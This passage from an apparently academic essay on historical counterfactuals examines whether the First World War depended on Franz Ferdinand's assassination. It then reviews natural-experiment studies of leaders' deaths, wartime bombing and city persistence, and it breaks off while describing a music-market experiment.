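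All three could have gone differently. If Italy had not seized Tripoli in 1911, a venture that many Italians opposed, the Balkan states might not have attacked the weakened Ottomans the next year, and Serbia would not have doubled its territory and population. Lebow thinks that if the timing had differed by just two years, Austria-Hungary would not have been so intent on destroying Serbia while Germany was willing to encourage it.

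These earlier accidents help to show that the war was contingent as of 1900 or 1910, but not that it depended on Princip, because the railways, the enlarged Serbia and the Russian resolve were already in place by June 1914. To argue that it did, Lebow also needs to claim that the assassination was a cause in its own right and changed what leaders in Vienna and Berlin were willing to do.

In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, Lebow lists six ways in which it did so, all of them "probably necessary" for war:

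- It challenged Austria-Hungary in a way that its leaders believed they had to answer forcefully.
- It shocked both emperors. Franz Josef had lost his heir, and Wilhelm II of Germany had lost a friend he had seen two weeks earlier.
- It removed the principal spokesman for peace in Vienna.
- It may have changed the mind of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had always refused to risk war.
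- It helped Bethmann Hollweg to win over the Social Democrats, without whose support he would not have fought.
- It allowed Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg to approach war in small steps, first by promising support to an injured ally and then by responding to Russia, so that they never had to see themselves as starting it.

If another incident had to meet all six conditions, and each had an independent one-in-two chance, only one incident in 64 would have met them all. But the conditions are not all independent. An attack on any senior Habsburg would have met the first two together. Some conditions could also have been met in other ways. The Social Democrats feared and disliked Tsarist Russia, so Russian mobilisation in a different quarrel might also have won their support. Thompson objects more generally that calling a factor necessary doesn't show how much it mattered compared with the others.

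Lebow's third point is the hardest to replace. The historian Samuel Williamson suggests imagining that the bullets had killed Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of the archduke. Potiorek belonged to the war party. Franz Ferdinand would have lived to argue for restraint alongside the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, whom he detested but who also opposed war. Lebow thinks the emperor would probably have sided with them. The murder of a governor by assassins armed from Serbia would still have been a serious provocation, but different people would have been deciding how to respond.

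### Why not before 1914?

Explanations that blame the war on alliances, nationalism or military planning must also account for why it did not happen sooner. In *First World War*, Mulligan asks why the great powers were at peace for 44 years before 1914 if the international system was so militarised. A cause that was just as strong in an earlier crisis that ended peacefully cannot by itself explain why the crisis of July 1914 ended in war.

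| Crisis | What set it off | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–6 | Germany challenges France over Morocco | An international conference |
| 1908–9 | Austria-Hungary annexes Bosnia | Russia and Serbia back down |
| 1911 | Germany sends a gunboat to Morocco | A colonial bargain with France |
| Late 1912 | Serbian troops reach the Adriatic | The powers negotiate in London |
| Spring 1913 | Montenegro takes the town of Scutari | Montenegro withdraws |
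| October 1913 | Serbian troops occupy parts of Albania | Serbia withdraws after an ultimatum |
| July 1914 | The archduke's assassination | A general war |

Levy and Mulligan's *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021) compares July 1914 with the three Balkan crises before it. Causes that change slowly were much the same in all four. But the balance of power in the Balkans changed as Serbia grew stronger, Bulgaria was defeated and Romania drifted away from its alliance with Vienna. Levy and Mulligan give this shift considerable weight, but they don't think it explains the war without the assassination, which killed the main advocate of peace in Vienna.

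The crisis of October 1913 is the most informative comparison because it came only eight months before Sarajevo and passed without war. The Balkan Wars were already over, so most of the shift in power had taken place. Austria-Hungary had a grievance against Serbia and sent an ultimatum demanding that Serbian troops leave Albania. Serbia complied, and Austria-Hungary did not attack. In July 1914 Serbia gave way again, accepting most of what Vienna demanded, but Austria-Hungary attacked anyway. Serbia's willingness to give way therefore can't account for the difference. Austria-Hungary attacked in 1914 because Vienna wanted a war and would no longer settle for concessions, as it had in October.

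Evidence from June 1914 suggests the assassination made a real difference, at least to the timing of the war. Lebow reports that the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, was beginning a diplomatic campaign that month to restore the empire's position in the Balkans, with the emperor's support and no talk of war. This counts against another possible explanation, that the empire's leaders had lost patience after a third Balkan crisis in a year and any incident in 1914 might have led to war.

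Franz Ferdinand wanted more Austrian influence in the Balkans, but he opposed war because he expected an attack on Serbia to bring in Russia, thought his own army unready, and feared that a war would prevent him from remaking the empire when he came to the throne. He once warned that a war with Russia would end with the overthrow of the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or both. Evans recalls having lunch with the archduke's grandson, who was sure that his grandfather would have prevented the war. A step-granddaughter of Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of staff who led the war party, was also there and did not disagree.

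### A failed attempt and no attempt

Levy and Mulligan distinguish between a failed assassination attempt and no attempt at all, which writers often treat as the same counterfactual. The difference matters because an accomplice of Princip had already thrown a grenade that morning, wounding two officers in the car behind the archduke's. Even if the procession had then kept to its route, Vienna would still have had to respond to an attack on the heir to the throne.

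A counterfactual with no assassination attempt has to change something earlier, and Lebow offers several possibilities. Franz Ferdinand had considered postponing the visit, and Dr Josip Sunarić, a leading member of the Bosnian parliament, had urged Potiorek to cancel it because the local population was so hostile. Princip could also have obeyed when the plotters' military sponsors in Belgrade tried to call him off.

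A failed attempt, unlike no attempt at all, would have given the war party in Vienna a grievance and a captured bomb-thrower to question about the source of his weapons. The war party would also have had to deal with Franz Ferdinand, who would still have been alive. He dismissed the grenade attack as madness and went on to the city hall. That is thin evidence about the policy he would have followed, but it doesn't suggest that he wanted revenge.

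Cancelling the visit looks safer than a failed attempt for the summer of 1914, but over several years the order may be reversed. The head of Serbian military intelligence, known as Apis, armed the assassins. The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, knew of the plot and was hostile to it. Lebow suggests that a failed attempt might have given Pašić the chance to bring Apis under control, as he did in the summer of 1915. If nobody had attacked the archduke, Apis would have remained free to organise something else. A writer who says only that Franz Ferdinand survives leaves out how he survives, which affects how soon the next crisis comes.

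### Would the peace have lasted?

Lebow puts the window for war at about two years and gives several reasons why it might have closed. The German general staff expected Russian rearmament and railways to make the Schlieffen Plan unworkable by 1916 or 1917. With no promising offensive left, German generals might have turned to defending both frontiers, which would have given them much less reason to strike first. Franz Ferdinand would have succeeded Franz Josef, who died in November 1916, and tried to reduce Hungary's power, probably by introducing universal suffrage there. The resulting quarrel with Hungary could have kept the empire too busy to attack Serbia. Russia might also have had its revolution, with similar results.

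The domestic crises Lebow describes would have made Austria-Hungary less able to start a war, but some would have made it more likely that another country would start one. A civil war in Hungary would have tempted Romania and Serbia, which had their own claims on Habsburg land, to intervene, and Russia might have supported them.

Levy's more direct objection, set out in Goertz and Levy's introduction, is that if German leaders believed they could no longer win after 1917, they had every reason to find or invent another pretext before then. Lebow uses this deadline to argue that the danger of war would have passed, but on Levy's account it would have made war more likely in the meantime.

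Lebow's own evidence offers a partial reply. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, had pressed for war for years, but the decision belonged to Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg. Both had repeatedly refused, and neither would accept responsibility for starting a European war. Moltke himself told Conrad in February 1913 that the German public would not support a war that Austria-Hungary provoked against an apparently conciliatory opponent. An obviously manufactured pretext would therefore have failed to persuade either the two leaders or the public.

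Germany would not necessarily have needed to manufacture a pretext for war. In July 1914 its leaders persuaded the public, and apparently themselves, that Russia was the aggressor because it had mobilised first. Any Balkan crisis serious enough to make Russia mobilise would have given them the same justification. Whether Bethmann Hollweg would have used it depends on whether he was already close to accepting war before the assassination or, as Lebow thinks possible, the assassination changed his mind. Levy and Mulligan leave open the possibility of a later German preventive war, and the evidence does not seem strong enough to rule it out.

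Even a lasting peace would not have determined what sort of century followed. Lebow sketches a happy version, in which Germany becomes democratic and Europe prospers, and a bleak one, in which a German-dominated continent and an Anglo-American bloc face each other with nuclear weapons. Evans objects that drawing such different futures from one event shows how arbitrary the method is. He also objects that writers who begin with a chance event often become rigid determinists afterwards, but Lebow avoids this by offering more than one future. The first objection is stronger, because Lebow can argue fairly well that the assassination mattered to war in 1914, but his argument gets steadily weaker as he moves on to 1930 or 1950.

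### Putting numbers on the streetcar

The catalyst formula, P = 1 − exp(−λ*pT*), can show how much the disagreement depends on *p*, the chance that a given crisis ends in war. The table above has seven crises in a little over nine years, so λ is about 0.75 a year. One of the seven ended in war, which suggests a *p* of 1/7. If the window stays open for three years, the chance that another crisis would have brought war is about 27 per cent. If *p* is one half, it is about 68 per cent.

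The first figure supports Lebow and the second supports Hinsley, but the lower value of *p* fits the record better. If *p* is one half, the chance of getting through six crises without war is 1 in 64. If *p* is 1/7, it is about 40 per cent. Someone who prefers the higher value therefore has to argue that crises had become more dangerous by 1914.

There are good reasons to think war would have come without the assassination, because the crises were not independent. Russia's retreat in 1909 kept the peace that year but made another retreat much less likely. The Moroccan crisis of 1911 encouraged Italy to take Tripoli, which led to the Balkan Wars and three more crises. Later crises also came closer together. If they had continued at an average of two a year, even a one-in-seven chance of war in each would have given a 58 per cent chance of war within three years.

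Levy's point about the German deadline has a similar effect. Suppose that *p* rises from 1/7 in the first year to 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third, as German generals see their last opportunity approaching. At 0.75 crises a year, the chance of war over the three years is about 49 per cent.

Franz Ferdinand's survival lowers the estimate. He was alive during all six crises that ended peacefully and dead during the seventh, so the relevant record for a world in which he lives may be no wars in six crises. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary war and one imaginary peaceful outcome, giving a *p* of 1/8. Leaving out July 1914 also lowers λ to about 0.65, and the chance of war over three years falls to about 22 per cent. This probably overstates the archduke's influence, because he had little to do with how the Moroccan crises ended.

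None of these figures measures how likely the war was, but they make it easier to see which evidence would change the estimate. Levy's chapter in Goertz and Levy breaks the path to war into necessary steps. He argues that Germany would not have backed Austria-Hungary without believing that Britain would stay out. A war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia could not have become a continental war without Russian intervention, and Germany would not have mobilised unless Russia had done so in some form. Suppose a new crisis has to pass three such steps: an Austrian attack, German support and Russian intervention. If each has a 60 per cent chance, given the ones before it, *p* is 22 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 51 per cent.

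A historian can look for evidence on each step separately. Records showing that Vienna came within a vote or two of attacking in October 1913 would raise the first probability. Evidence that Bethmann Hollweg had accepted the generals' case for war before 28 June would raise the second. Signs that Russia might have refused to back Serbia in a quarrel where Serbia was clearly at fault would lower the third. On present evidence, a war in the summer of 1914 looks unlikely without the assassination, but a general war by 1917 remains a serious possibility, with a chance of perhaps one in four to one in two.

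### A German victory in the East and a failed invasion in 1688

Tetlock, Lebow and Parker (2006), in *Unmaking the West*, applied second-order counterfactuals to the rise of Western Europe and North America to world dominance. They warn that changing the winner of one battle is not enough. A writer who removes the British Empire, for instance, also has to make sure no other Western country takes its place.

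Holger Herwig's "Hitler Wins in the East but Germany Still Loses World War II" considers a far larger change than a missed bullet, yet the force that restores the outcome is fairly easy to identify. Defeating the Soviet Union would not have defeated the United States or stopped its atomic bomb programme, which began with Germany in mind and tested a bomb in July 1945. To avoid defeat, Germany would have needed to make peace with the Western powers, or find some defence against them, before the bomb was ready.

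This case is stronger than the usual streetcar argument because the force was already operating and did not depend on another incident. But it applies only to whether Hitler's Germany would have survived. The people of the occupied Soviet Union would have been under German rule for years longer, and most of them would have died. Without a victorious Red Army, there would also have been no Soviet bloc in Eastern Europe.

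Jack Goldstone considers a much smaller change. In November 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange landed in England with an army and replaced the Catholic king, James II. Goldstone asks whether the world would be "modern" if the invasion had failed. Carla Pestana titled her reply "Nineteenth-Century British Imperialism Undone with a Single Shell Fragment", which shows how much history the counterfactual makes depend on one small event.

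How the invasion fails makes a great difference. A storm drove William's fleet back to port in October, but it sailed again less than two weeks later. William could therefore recover from bad weather, at least while the season and his money lasted. His death from a shell fragment would have been harder to recover from, because nobody else combined his army, his Dutch backing and his wife's claim to the throne. James's English opponents would have remained, but they might have waited years for another leader.

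The longer step, from a Catholic king in London to a world without modern industry, is harder to defend. England would still have had its coal, and the Dutch and French had capital and scientists of their own. These possible restoring forces are more convincing for industry somewhere in Europe by 1900 than for British industry in 1800. In Goldstone's counterfactual, the change lasts only if industrialisation depended on a rare combination of conditions that existed only in England and that James would have destroyed. If several countries were already moving towards industrialisation, a failed invasion would have changed which of them industrialised first and when, with large consequences for the British Empire, but it would not have prevented modern industry.

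## Natural experiments: leaders who lived or died, cities that recovered or did not

Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 with Franz Ferdinand alive, but assassins have attacked many rulers, and whether the ruler died has often depended on a few centimetres or a few minutes. If luck decided who died, the countries whose rulers survived can serve as a comparison group, because they are a fair guide to what would have happened in the other countries had their rulers lived.

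In a *natural experiment*, a change happens as if at random, so researchers can compare the cases it affected with those it didn't. Olken (2012) explains why randomness matters in a set of lecture slides, *Leaders*. American presidents are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a change of president would measure the effects of the recession as well as those of the president.

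### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

The economists Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They classed 251 of these as serious, meaning that the attacker used the weapon. Fifty-nine leaders died.

Comparing leaders who were assassinated with leaders who narrowly escaped removes most of the bias that comes from comparing countries with and without assassination attempts. Attempts tend to happen in troubled times, and the troubles have consequences of their own. In November 1939, Georg Elser's bomb wrecked a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Hitler had cut his speech short because fog kept him from flying back to Berlin, and the fog had nothing to do with German politics. Some differences between deaths and escapes remain, since a pistol at close range kills more often than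 a homemade bomb, so the fairest comparison is between attacks with similar weapons.

A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Its later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow lawful procedures. There were still signs of the effect ten years later. The deaths of democratic leaders had no such effect.

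These figures compare a death with an escape, not an attempt with no attempt. Fewer than one serious attempt in four killed its target. Suppose, for illustration, that a death raises the chance of a democratic transition by 10 percentage points, while an escape lowers it by 3 because the ruler arrests opponents. The gap between the two is 13 points, but across 59 deaths and 192 escapes the effects almost cancel, and the average attempt shifts the chance by less than a tenth of a point. The average effect of an attempt can therefore be close to zero even when it matters a lot in each country whether the target dies.

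The evidence rests on few cases. Even if all 59 leaders who died had been autocrats, a 13-percentage-point increase in the chance of a move towards democracy would amount to fewer than eight additional moves in 130 years. The effects on war were limited, mainly to the intensity of small-scale conflicts. General wars are too rare for a sample of this size to show whether a leader's death tends to start one.

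### Deaths from illness and accident

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. Assassins choose when to act, but the timing of these deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. For each leader, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

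Growth sometimes changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after his death. In Mozambique, growth averaged minus 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party communist state, and 2.4 per cent after he died in 1986. But across all 57 cases, the average change in growth was minus 0.1 percentage points. Some successors were better than the leader they replaced and some were worse.

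Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more, in either direction, around these deaths than at other dates. In the countries they studied, annual growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between two five-year averages would have a standard deviation of roughly 3.8 points even if leaders had no influence. Around the deaths, the variance of that difference was 31 per cent higher. If each successor is an independent draw from the same pool as the dead leader, the extra variance implies that a leader one standard deviation above average, better than about five in six leaders, adds about 1.5 points to growth each year. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true figure is higher, because the old and new leaders then differ less than two random draws would.

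As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the unusual changes in growth disappeared. Growth also did not predict when leaders would die. The leaders who died were on average eight years older than the typical leader in power, but otherwise broadly similar.

By the same arithmetic, a single death is weak evidence of a leader's influence. Including that influence raises the standard deviation of the change in growth only from 3.8 to about 4.3 points, so the change of leader accounts for less than a quarter of the variance. If growth jumps by four points after a ruler dies, the best guess is that the new ruler caused about one point of it. The rest is fluctuation that the country might have had around any other date. China and Mozambique are memorable because their changes were so large, which also makes them poor guides to the usual case.

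As with assassinations, the effect came from autocracies. Jones and Olken estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points in autocracies, and they detected no effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was particularly strong in those without political parties and undetectable in those with them. It was also much stronger in those without a legislature. One plausible reading is that a ruling party or parliament acts as a restoring force, holding any leader to much the same policy. But autocracies with parties and legislatures differ from others in many ways, and Jones and Olken call this part of their evidence suggestive.

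Monetary policy changed substantially after leaders died, but the evidence on trade and government spending was ambiguous. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in foreign or civil wars, though they warn that wars may be too rare for their method to detect a change.

The study covers only a few years on either side of each death, so it cannot show whether the effects last. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for five years leaves national income nearly 8 per cent higher. If growth then returns to what it would have been, the gap in income persists. The gap compounds if the faster growth continues, and disappears if a later government makes up the difference. Moving the "after" period one or two years later gave broadly similar results, which rules out a brief disturbance during the handover as the explanation but provides little evidence about effects a generation later.

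### Cities after the bombing of Japan

Bombing is a far larger change than a leader's death, but cities have the advantage that researchers can track their populations for decades. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tests three theories of what determines the size of cities, using the American bombing of Japan, most of which took place in the last five months of the Second World War.

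In one theory, cities grow at random, so a city that loses a fifth of its people should stay a fifth smaller than it would have been. Another theory attributes a city's size to lasting features of its site, such as a harbour or a plain, which bombs do not remove, so the city should recover. In a third, size itself is an advantage, because firms want to be near suppliers and workers, and workers want to be near firms. A city might then recover from a small loss, but a large enough one could lead people and firms to go elsewhere, perhaps permanently.

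The damage a city suffered from bombing often depended on things unrelated to its prospects. Sapporo was largely out of range. The Americans spared Niigata from heavy raids to keep it as a possible target for an atomic bomb. Early raids on Nagoya burned gaps through the city that acted as firebreaks in later raids. The bomber carrying the second atomic bomb went on to Nagasaki only because cloud hid its primary target, Kokura.

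Davis and Weinstein followed 303 cities. They used buildings destroyed and people killed, per head of population, to estimate how much of each city's change in size between 1940 and 1947 was due to bombing, and then looked at growth after 1947. On their simplest estimate, the typical city had fully recovered its relative size by 1960. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the typical city had made up about 76 per cent of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

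The 76 per cent figure gives a rough value for the constant multiplier *a*. If 24 per cent of the gap was left after thirteen years, *a* was about 0.9 a year, and the gap halved roughly every six years. Between 6 and 43 per cent of the gap could have remained in 1960, given the estimate's margin of error, and the figure for 1965 is compatible with more than a quarter remaining. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with random growth, under which none of the gap should have closed.

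One objection is that the cities recovered because refugees went home. In the 144 cities that suffered casualties, an average of only 1 per cent of the population died, and most of the population loss came from people who left after losing their houses. Their return shows that people are attached to their homes, which need not have much to do with a city's natural advantages, such as a harbour. Davis and Weinstein answer with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On their figures, which they consider too low, the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's. Returning refugees could not make up for these deaths, and fear of radiation gave people a reason to stay away, yet both cities went back to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly.

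Government money doesn't explain much of the recovery either. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55 to 96 per cent. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) extended the test to eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. The typical city regained its population, its share of national manufacturing and even its particular industries.

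People came back, but it is less certain why. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of individual blocks in Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was the city's main hub again within five years, and that the observed features of the location did not explain its recovery. One possibility is that everybody expected the old centre to recover, so shops and employers went there because they thought the others would. In that case, the expectation itself would have helped restore the centre, and the recovery would have been less secure than it looks, because a firm public decision to build a new centre elsewhere might have changed what people expected.

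A city's overall recovery can also hide lasting differences between its neighbourhoods. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a Broadstreet article on the firebombing of Tokyo, reports slightly worse social and economic outcomes in harder-hit neighbourhoods decades after the war, although the city as a whole had recovered. For some outcomes, the differences vary from year to year.

If the sky over Kokura had been clear, different people would have died, but the relative sizes of Kokura and Nagasaki in 1965 would probably have been much the same.

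### The same war in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia

Japan was an industrial country with strong cities, and recovery might be harder in a poor, rural one. A family or district that loses what it has there may be unable to save enough to rebuild. Economists call this a *poverty trap*, and it would make a temporary loss permanent. Vietnam in the 1970s was a likely place to find one. It was among the fifteen poorest countries in the world in 1976, and the United States had dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that its air force dropped in Europe and the Pacific together during the Second World War.

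*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts. About 70 per cent of the ordnance fell on a tenth of them, and the worst destruction was in Quang Tri province, where only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Because generals choose targets for reasons that may also affect later growth, Miguel and Roland used the border between North and South Vietnam, which foreign diplomats had placed near the 17th parallel in 1954. The Soviet Union had wanted it further south and the United States further north. Districts near the border were bombed more largely because of where the negotiators drew it, so distance from it can substitute for random assignment.

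On this estimate, average bombing raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points compared with no bombing, when the average rate was 41 per cent. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 1.9 points to an increase of 3.5. Miguel and Roland also did not find robust harm to consumption, literacy, electricity supply or population density. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, then to have caught up. Average bombing was associated with about 10 percentage points more growth in consumption over the following decade. The government had also invested more in those areas in the early 1980s, so the recovery was partly due to policy.

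In a 2023 corrigendum to their article, Miguel and Roland reported that they had placed every district about two degrees of latitude too far north and had assigned 17 districts to the wrong side of the old border. These errors affected a measure central to the study, distance from a line of latitude, but the corrected distances track the original ones closely and the main findings remained largely unchanged.

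A larger limitation is that comparing districts cannot reveal a loss they all shared. Miguel and Roland point out that in 2005 income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam, compared with $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, neither of which had suffered the American war. Those countries differ from Vietnam in many other ways, so the gap is not a precise measure of the war's effect. But the war might have made the whole country much poorer while leaving heavily bombed districts no worse off than their neighbours. The claim that the effects of the bombing disappeared is therefore about differences between places within Vietnam, and does not mean that the country would have been the same without the war.

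Yamada and Yamada (2021), in *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development*, studied some 10,000 villages in Laos, using satellite measurements of light at night to estimate economic activity. They found no robust lasting effect in the south, but in the north the more heavily bombed villages were still worse off forty years after the war. About 30 per cent of the bombs dropped on Laos failed to explode. These are an obvious reason for slow recovery, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since the south has them too. The northern estimate relies on each village's distance from the most heavily bombed village in Xieng Khouang province, which may also reflect other differences between villages.

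Lenhart, Norris and Ta (2026), in *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities*, tested the effect of unexploded bombs more directly. A bomb that lands on soft ground is less likely to go off, because the soil absorbs the force that should trigger the fuse. The researchers matched records of 115,273 American bombing missions to a soil map made before most of the bombing. They compared places just inside and just outside the bombed areas, separately for soft and hard ground. Soil type was unrelated to where the bombs fell or how many there were.

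More than thirty years after the war, women in bombed places on soft soil were less healthy than their unbombed neighbours, by about 7 per cent of a standard deviation, while women in bombed places on hard soil were healthier, by about 6 per cent. These differences are small, but incomes and village infrastructure followed the same pattern. Farmers in bombed places on soft soil cultivated less land, borrowed less and invested less in their plots. On hard soil, where the bombs had exploded, people rebuilt with newer equipment and better infrastructure, and in some respects overtook villages that had never had to replace theirs.

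Lenhart and colleagues express the difference in a simple growth model. Destroying a village's roads and tools reduces its capital once, and saving gradually replaces it. Unexploded bombs reduce what the village can produce every year. Lower output leaves less to save, so the loss grows until output settles at a lower stable level. In their example, a 10 per cent drag on productivity eventually lowers output by about 15 per cent.

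A place is likely to recover when the original cause of the damage has stopped and the things that made the place productive are still there, but a loss persists when the event leaves behind a cause that keeps operating. This distinction explains much of the disagreement among the bombing studies. A historian tracing the effects of a lost battle or an epidemic can likewise ask whether anything from the event was still doing damage by some later date.

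### A hub that moved and towns that stayed

An event's effects can also outlast it because something else filled the gap in the meantime. Before the Second World War, Berlin was the hub of German air travel. The division of Germany left West Berlin an enclave inside the communist East, and the hub moved to Frankfurt. In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011) treat division and reunification as a pair of natural experiments. If Berlin had been the hub because of its location or its importance as a city, reunification in 1990 should have started to bring the traffic back. They found no evidence that it did.

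Air hubs are an extreme case of the advantages of size because passengers changing planes want many onward flights, and airlines put their flights where those passengers are. Several German cities could have become the country's main hub, but there was room for only one. By 1990 Frankfurt had the terminals, the connections and the airlines' commitments, and moving them to Berlin would have cost more than Berlin's advantages were worth. Redding and colleagues interpret the hub's earlier move from Berlin to Frankfurt as a shift from one stable arrangement to another.

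The interruption also lasted much longer in Berlin than in Japan. Japan's heavy bombing lasted months, and no rival city had time to take over Hiroshima's business, whereas Berlin was cut off for four decades. Two cases can't establish how long an interruption has to last before the change becomes permanent, and a hub differs from a city in other ways. Still, a writer who claims that a temporary loss would have had a permanent effect should be able to say who would have filled the gap and how quickly.

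American river towns are the opposite case, because they remained after their original advantage disappeared. In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied portage sites, where rapids and waterfalls had forced traders to unload their boats and carry the goods overland. Many lie along the fall line, where rivers in the south-eastern United States drop from higher ground to the coastal plain. Towns such as Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia grew up there. Railways and canals later made portage unnecessary.

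Bleakley and Lin compared the points where rivers cross the fall line with other places along the same rivers and the same line. People still cluster at the crossings, long after anyone had to carry a boat's cargo around the falls. This persistence is much easier to demonstrate than in Maruyama's example of an imaginary settler who founded a city because of one beautiful morning, which left no trace of the cause. At the fall line, we know the cause and roughly when it stopped operating.

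The portage towns also suggest a second explanation for the recovery of Japan's bombed cities. A city might have recovered because its site was still valuable or because, as in Richmond, people expected others to be there. Both explanations predict recovery from a short shock. Their predictions differ only if the site loses its value, and the bombing did not test that case.

### When neighbouring places are not independent

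The portage study is one of many in which economists link present-day differences between places to events centuries ago. Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these findings may be coincidences, because neighbouring places resemble each other in income, climate, religion and much else. Two maps that each consist of large patches of similar values will often seem to match, even if nothing connects them.

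Miguel and Roland's sample has 584 Vietnamese districts, grouped into 55 provinces. If the districts within each province were identical, there would effectively be only 55 observations, and the margin of error would be more than three times as wide as if all 584 were independent. A result that looked overwhelming could then be well within the range expected by chance.

Kelly re-examined more than two dozen published studies. In most of them, artificial noise, arranged in patches like real geographical data, often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable did. The apparent precision of the results was therefore no reason to believe the historical explanations, although this does not prove them false.

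Researchers can reply by measuring the uncertainty properly or by choosing a comparison that distant similarities cannot distort. Miguel and Roland allowed for similarities between districts in the same province, and their results barely changed when they used a method that allows for similarities between any nearby districts. Lenhart and colleagues compared places on either side of a boundary, where climate and earlier prosperity should be almost the same. They also repeated the analysis with false boundaries, placed where no bombing line existed, as Jones and Olken did with false dates for leaders' deaths. If patchy geography were producing the effect, false boundaries should often produce it too, and the real results passed this test.

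Kelly's criticism weakens both the claim that changes persist and the claim that they wash out, because a wider margin of error makes the data compatible with no lasting effect and also with a larger one. It is most damaging to studies that compare whole countries or distant regions without a sharp event. The Japanese bombing study is less vulnerable to it because it follows the same cities before and after a known shock, although neighbouring cities' post-war growth may still have been partly correlated.

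### From large shocks to small changes

Recovery from a large shock is good evidence that a city would recover from smaller shocks of the same kind, and most counterfactuals begin with something much smaller than the bombing of a country. If Hiroshima regained its place among Japanese cities after losing a fifth of its people, it would hardly have lost that place because of a fire that destroyed one district.

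The lasting effect of a large shock is not evidence that a small one would also last. Germany's air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt during the forty years Berlin was cut off, and it stayed there after reunification, but this does not suggest that one lost airline contract in 1935 would have moved it. A small change might have mattered more in the late 1940s, when West Germany needed a replacement for Berlin and several cities were candidates. Decisions made then, like the first draws from an urn, could have had effects that the same decisions would not have had ten years later.

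The deaths of leaders are closer to the minimal rewrites that historians prefer. A leader's blocked artery is a small physical event, but in an autocracy it can alter the country's growth for years. Jones and Olken's averages are only a starting point for estimating the effect of a particular ruler's death. The next step is to find out who would have succeeded the ruler, what that person wanted to do and who could have stopped them.

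After Machel died in an air crash, Mozambique's government under his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved to free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels, and the economy recovered. Machel had already signed a non-aggression pact with South Africa, the rebels' main backer, and taken Mozambique into the International Monetary Fund, both in 1984. Some of the same reforms would probably have followed if he had lived, perhaps later and on different terms, so we cannot tell from the sharp turn in the growth figures how much of the recovery depended on his death.

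## Experiments that rerun the same start many times

Researchers can start the same process many times on a website or in a laboratory flask and see how much the results differ, but nobody can rerun Mozambique's history after 1986 with Machel alive. We can't measure that spread from a single history. When a song reaches number one, for example, we can't tell from the chart whether it would have done so in nearly every rerun or in one out of ten.

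If copies that start the same end up very different, small accidents along the way must have caused the difference, even if nobody can identify them. Researchers can also change one thing in some copies and leave the others alone, which shows how much the change adds to the existing variation. The number of copies limits what they can conclude. If all eight reruns end the same way, the chance of that ending in any one rerun could still be as low as 69 per cent, since eight in a row would then happen about once in twenty tries.

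### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. A program randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and much the same kind of audience.

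Downloads by participants who saw no download counts were used to measure a song's quality, meaning how much it appealed to this audience when people chose independently. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 choosing independently. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

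The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two songs, scaled to run from 0, when all songs have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one song has everything. If *m* is a song's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, then

G = (sum of |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / 2S

where each pair counts twice, once in each order. Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent have a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

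They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between every pair of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. If a song has 2 per cent of downloads in four worlds and 6 per cent in the other four, its share differs by 4 points in 16 pairs and is equal in the other 12, so its unpredictability is about 2.3 points. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average over all 48 songs.

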